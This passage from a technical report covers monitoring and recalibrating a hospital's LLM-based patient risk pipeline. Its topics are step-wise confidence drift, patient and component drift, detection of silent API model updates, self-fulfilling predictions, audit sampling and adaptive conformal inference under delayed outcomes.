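Some pipelines update their confidence as they work through a case. Lin and colleagues tested this by having four language models state, at each step of a task, the probability that they would eventually succeed. Two models answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps, and the other two played the household game ALFWorld in up to 50 steps. The baseline was a logistic regression that used only the number of steps taken so far.

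In the table, a gap is the average stated confidence minus the success rate, in percentage points.

| Task and model | ECE of stated confidence | Early gap | Late gap | Better at ranking runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | −10 | +29 | No clear difference |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.248 | +25 | +61 | Stated confidence |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | −12 | +42 | Step count |
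| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | +30 | +83 | Step count |

The step count was better calibrated in all four tests, though for Qwen2.5-32B the difference could be due to chance. It also ranked runs well on ALFWorld, because failing runs tend to use up all 50 steps. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, so it tended to be higher for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded.

All four models became more overconfident towards the end, although Gemini's late gap rests on only 13 checkpoints. Pooling the checkpoints hid this drift because early underconfidence and late overconfidence partly cancelled out. For Qwen2.5-32B, one recalibration function fitted to all steps lowered the pooled ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

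If the hospital rescores patients every few hours, it should check the gap separately by time since admission and compare the pipeline with a baseline that uses only that time. The baseline must not use the total length of stay, which is still unknown when the patient is scored. In the HotpotQA test with Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, against 13% of those that reached the step limit, so a baseline given the final length would have some information about the result.

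### Changes in the patients

When the mix of patients changes, a model's probabilities can become unreliable even if it still ranks patients well. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 on outside patients, but its calibration slope was 0.30 and only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

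How to correct a model that has drifted depends on the type of drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, where the overall risk changes but the predictors keep their relative weights, from structural drift, where the weights change too. Updating the baseline risk corrects level drift, but structural drift requires refitting the model. In the paper's registry of intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020, many individual risk factors changed in importance, yet the model as a whole showed only level drift.

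*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed three surgical risk models for ten years. An automatic drift detector led to two recalibrations of the death model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model. These updates targeted the whole population and sometimes widened performance gaps between groups defined by race or sex. The hospital should therefore repeat its subgroup checks after every update.

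### Changes in the components

A changed prompt, a new language model or a retrained predictor can invalidate the recalibration functions, the merging weights and the thresholds. Before switching, the hospital can run the new version on a fixed set of stored patients and measure the share of decisions that change. *RADE* (2026) proposes this share as a measure of drift, and recommends also testing on a second set of fresh cases. Staff can then inspect the decisions that changed. The estimated risk can change even when the decision doesn't, so the hospital should also recheck calibration. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds an automatic gate that blocks an update if it fails set standards.

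This works only if the hospital knows about the change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but general names such as "deepseek-chat" can point to a new model without notice. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify which model was running. A dated or versioned name is therefore safer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same.

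*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes in the model behind an API. The method sends the single letter "x" every hour, requests one token, and compares the average token probabilities over successive days. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, almost all of them in open-weight models run by hosting companies, and none across OpenAI's 19. A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices. The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text and looks for prompts on which a tiny change in the model strongly alters the answers. Neither method shows whether calibration has worsened, so an alert should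 trigger a rerun of the stored patients.

### Decisions that change the outcome

A successful pipeline can look miscalibrated. Suppose the urgent-care team halves the risk of patients who would otherwise have a 70% chance of deteriorating. Only 35% of them then deteriorate, so the predictor appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates on these outcomes, the predictor will give the next such patient a risk of 0.35, which falls in the review band, and the pipeline won't call the team.

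van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model that is well calibrated both before launch and while it guides treatment has not changed outcomes, and so is useless for those decisions. Good discrimination is no proof of benefit either. In their example, a hospital withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts short survival. Those tumours respond best to the treatment, so these patients die sooner, and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

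*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a safe update needs recent data on care without the model. One source is a hold-out group, whose patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026), so some of them miss a useful alert. Randomising only patients near a decision threshold would do less harm. At a risk of 0.27, routine care and a review have almost the same expected cost (0.81 and 0.80), so the hospital could choose between them at random, but it would learn only about patients near that risk.

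### Audits and late outcomes

The record eventually shows who deteriorated, but someone has to check whether the language model read a note correctly. If staff check only the cases the pipeline sends them, they see mostly hard ones. Lin and colleagues recommend either switching off the control rule during evaluation or correcting for this selection.

A random audit of automatic decisions makes the correction possible. Suppose the pipeline accepts 800 readings and sends 200 to staff, who find 60 errors in those 200. Staff also audit a random 80 of the accepted readings and find 4 errors. Each audited reading represents ten accepted ones, so the estimate is 40 errors among the 800, and 100 among all 1,000, or 10%. Counting every checked reading equally would give 64 out of 280, or 23%. Because the audit is small, the error rate among accepted readings could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.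 Auditors should read the notes before they see the language model's answer, so they don't anchor on it.

Outcomes also arrive late, so in the meantime the hospital can watch figures that don't require labels, such as the average risk, the share of patients assigned to each action and the share of "not stated" answers. A sudden jump in any of them is a reason to investigate, but does not by itself justify refitting.

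### Prediction sets that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the allowed miss rate after each result. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, extend it to outcomes that arrive τ cases late:

α(t + τ) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the rate in use for case t, γ is the step size, and miss(t) is 1 if the set for case t left out the truth and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate in use by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits offset one miss.

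They prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target even when the data change, but delay weakens the guarantee. If the rate in use starts at 0.10, the average miss rate over T cases is within

τ × (0.9/γ + 1) / T

of the target. For 10,000 patients and γ = 0.01, this is 0.9 percentage points with a delay of one case and 22 points with a delay of 24, which is what the hospital would face with one new patient an hour. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the 22 points to 4.6, but a single miss then nearly halves the rate in use, so the sets change size abruptly. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually smaller.

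The guarantee applies to average coverage over time, so coverage can be poor for a week even when the yearly average is good. As with ordinary conformal sets, patients who deteriorate also need their own guarantee, which here requires a separate sequence of updates. At a 5% event rate, only 500 of the 10,000 patients would contribute to that sequence. With γ = 0.01, the limit on the gap between average and target coverage would be 18 percentage points even with the shortest delay.
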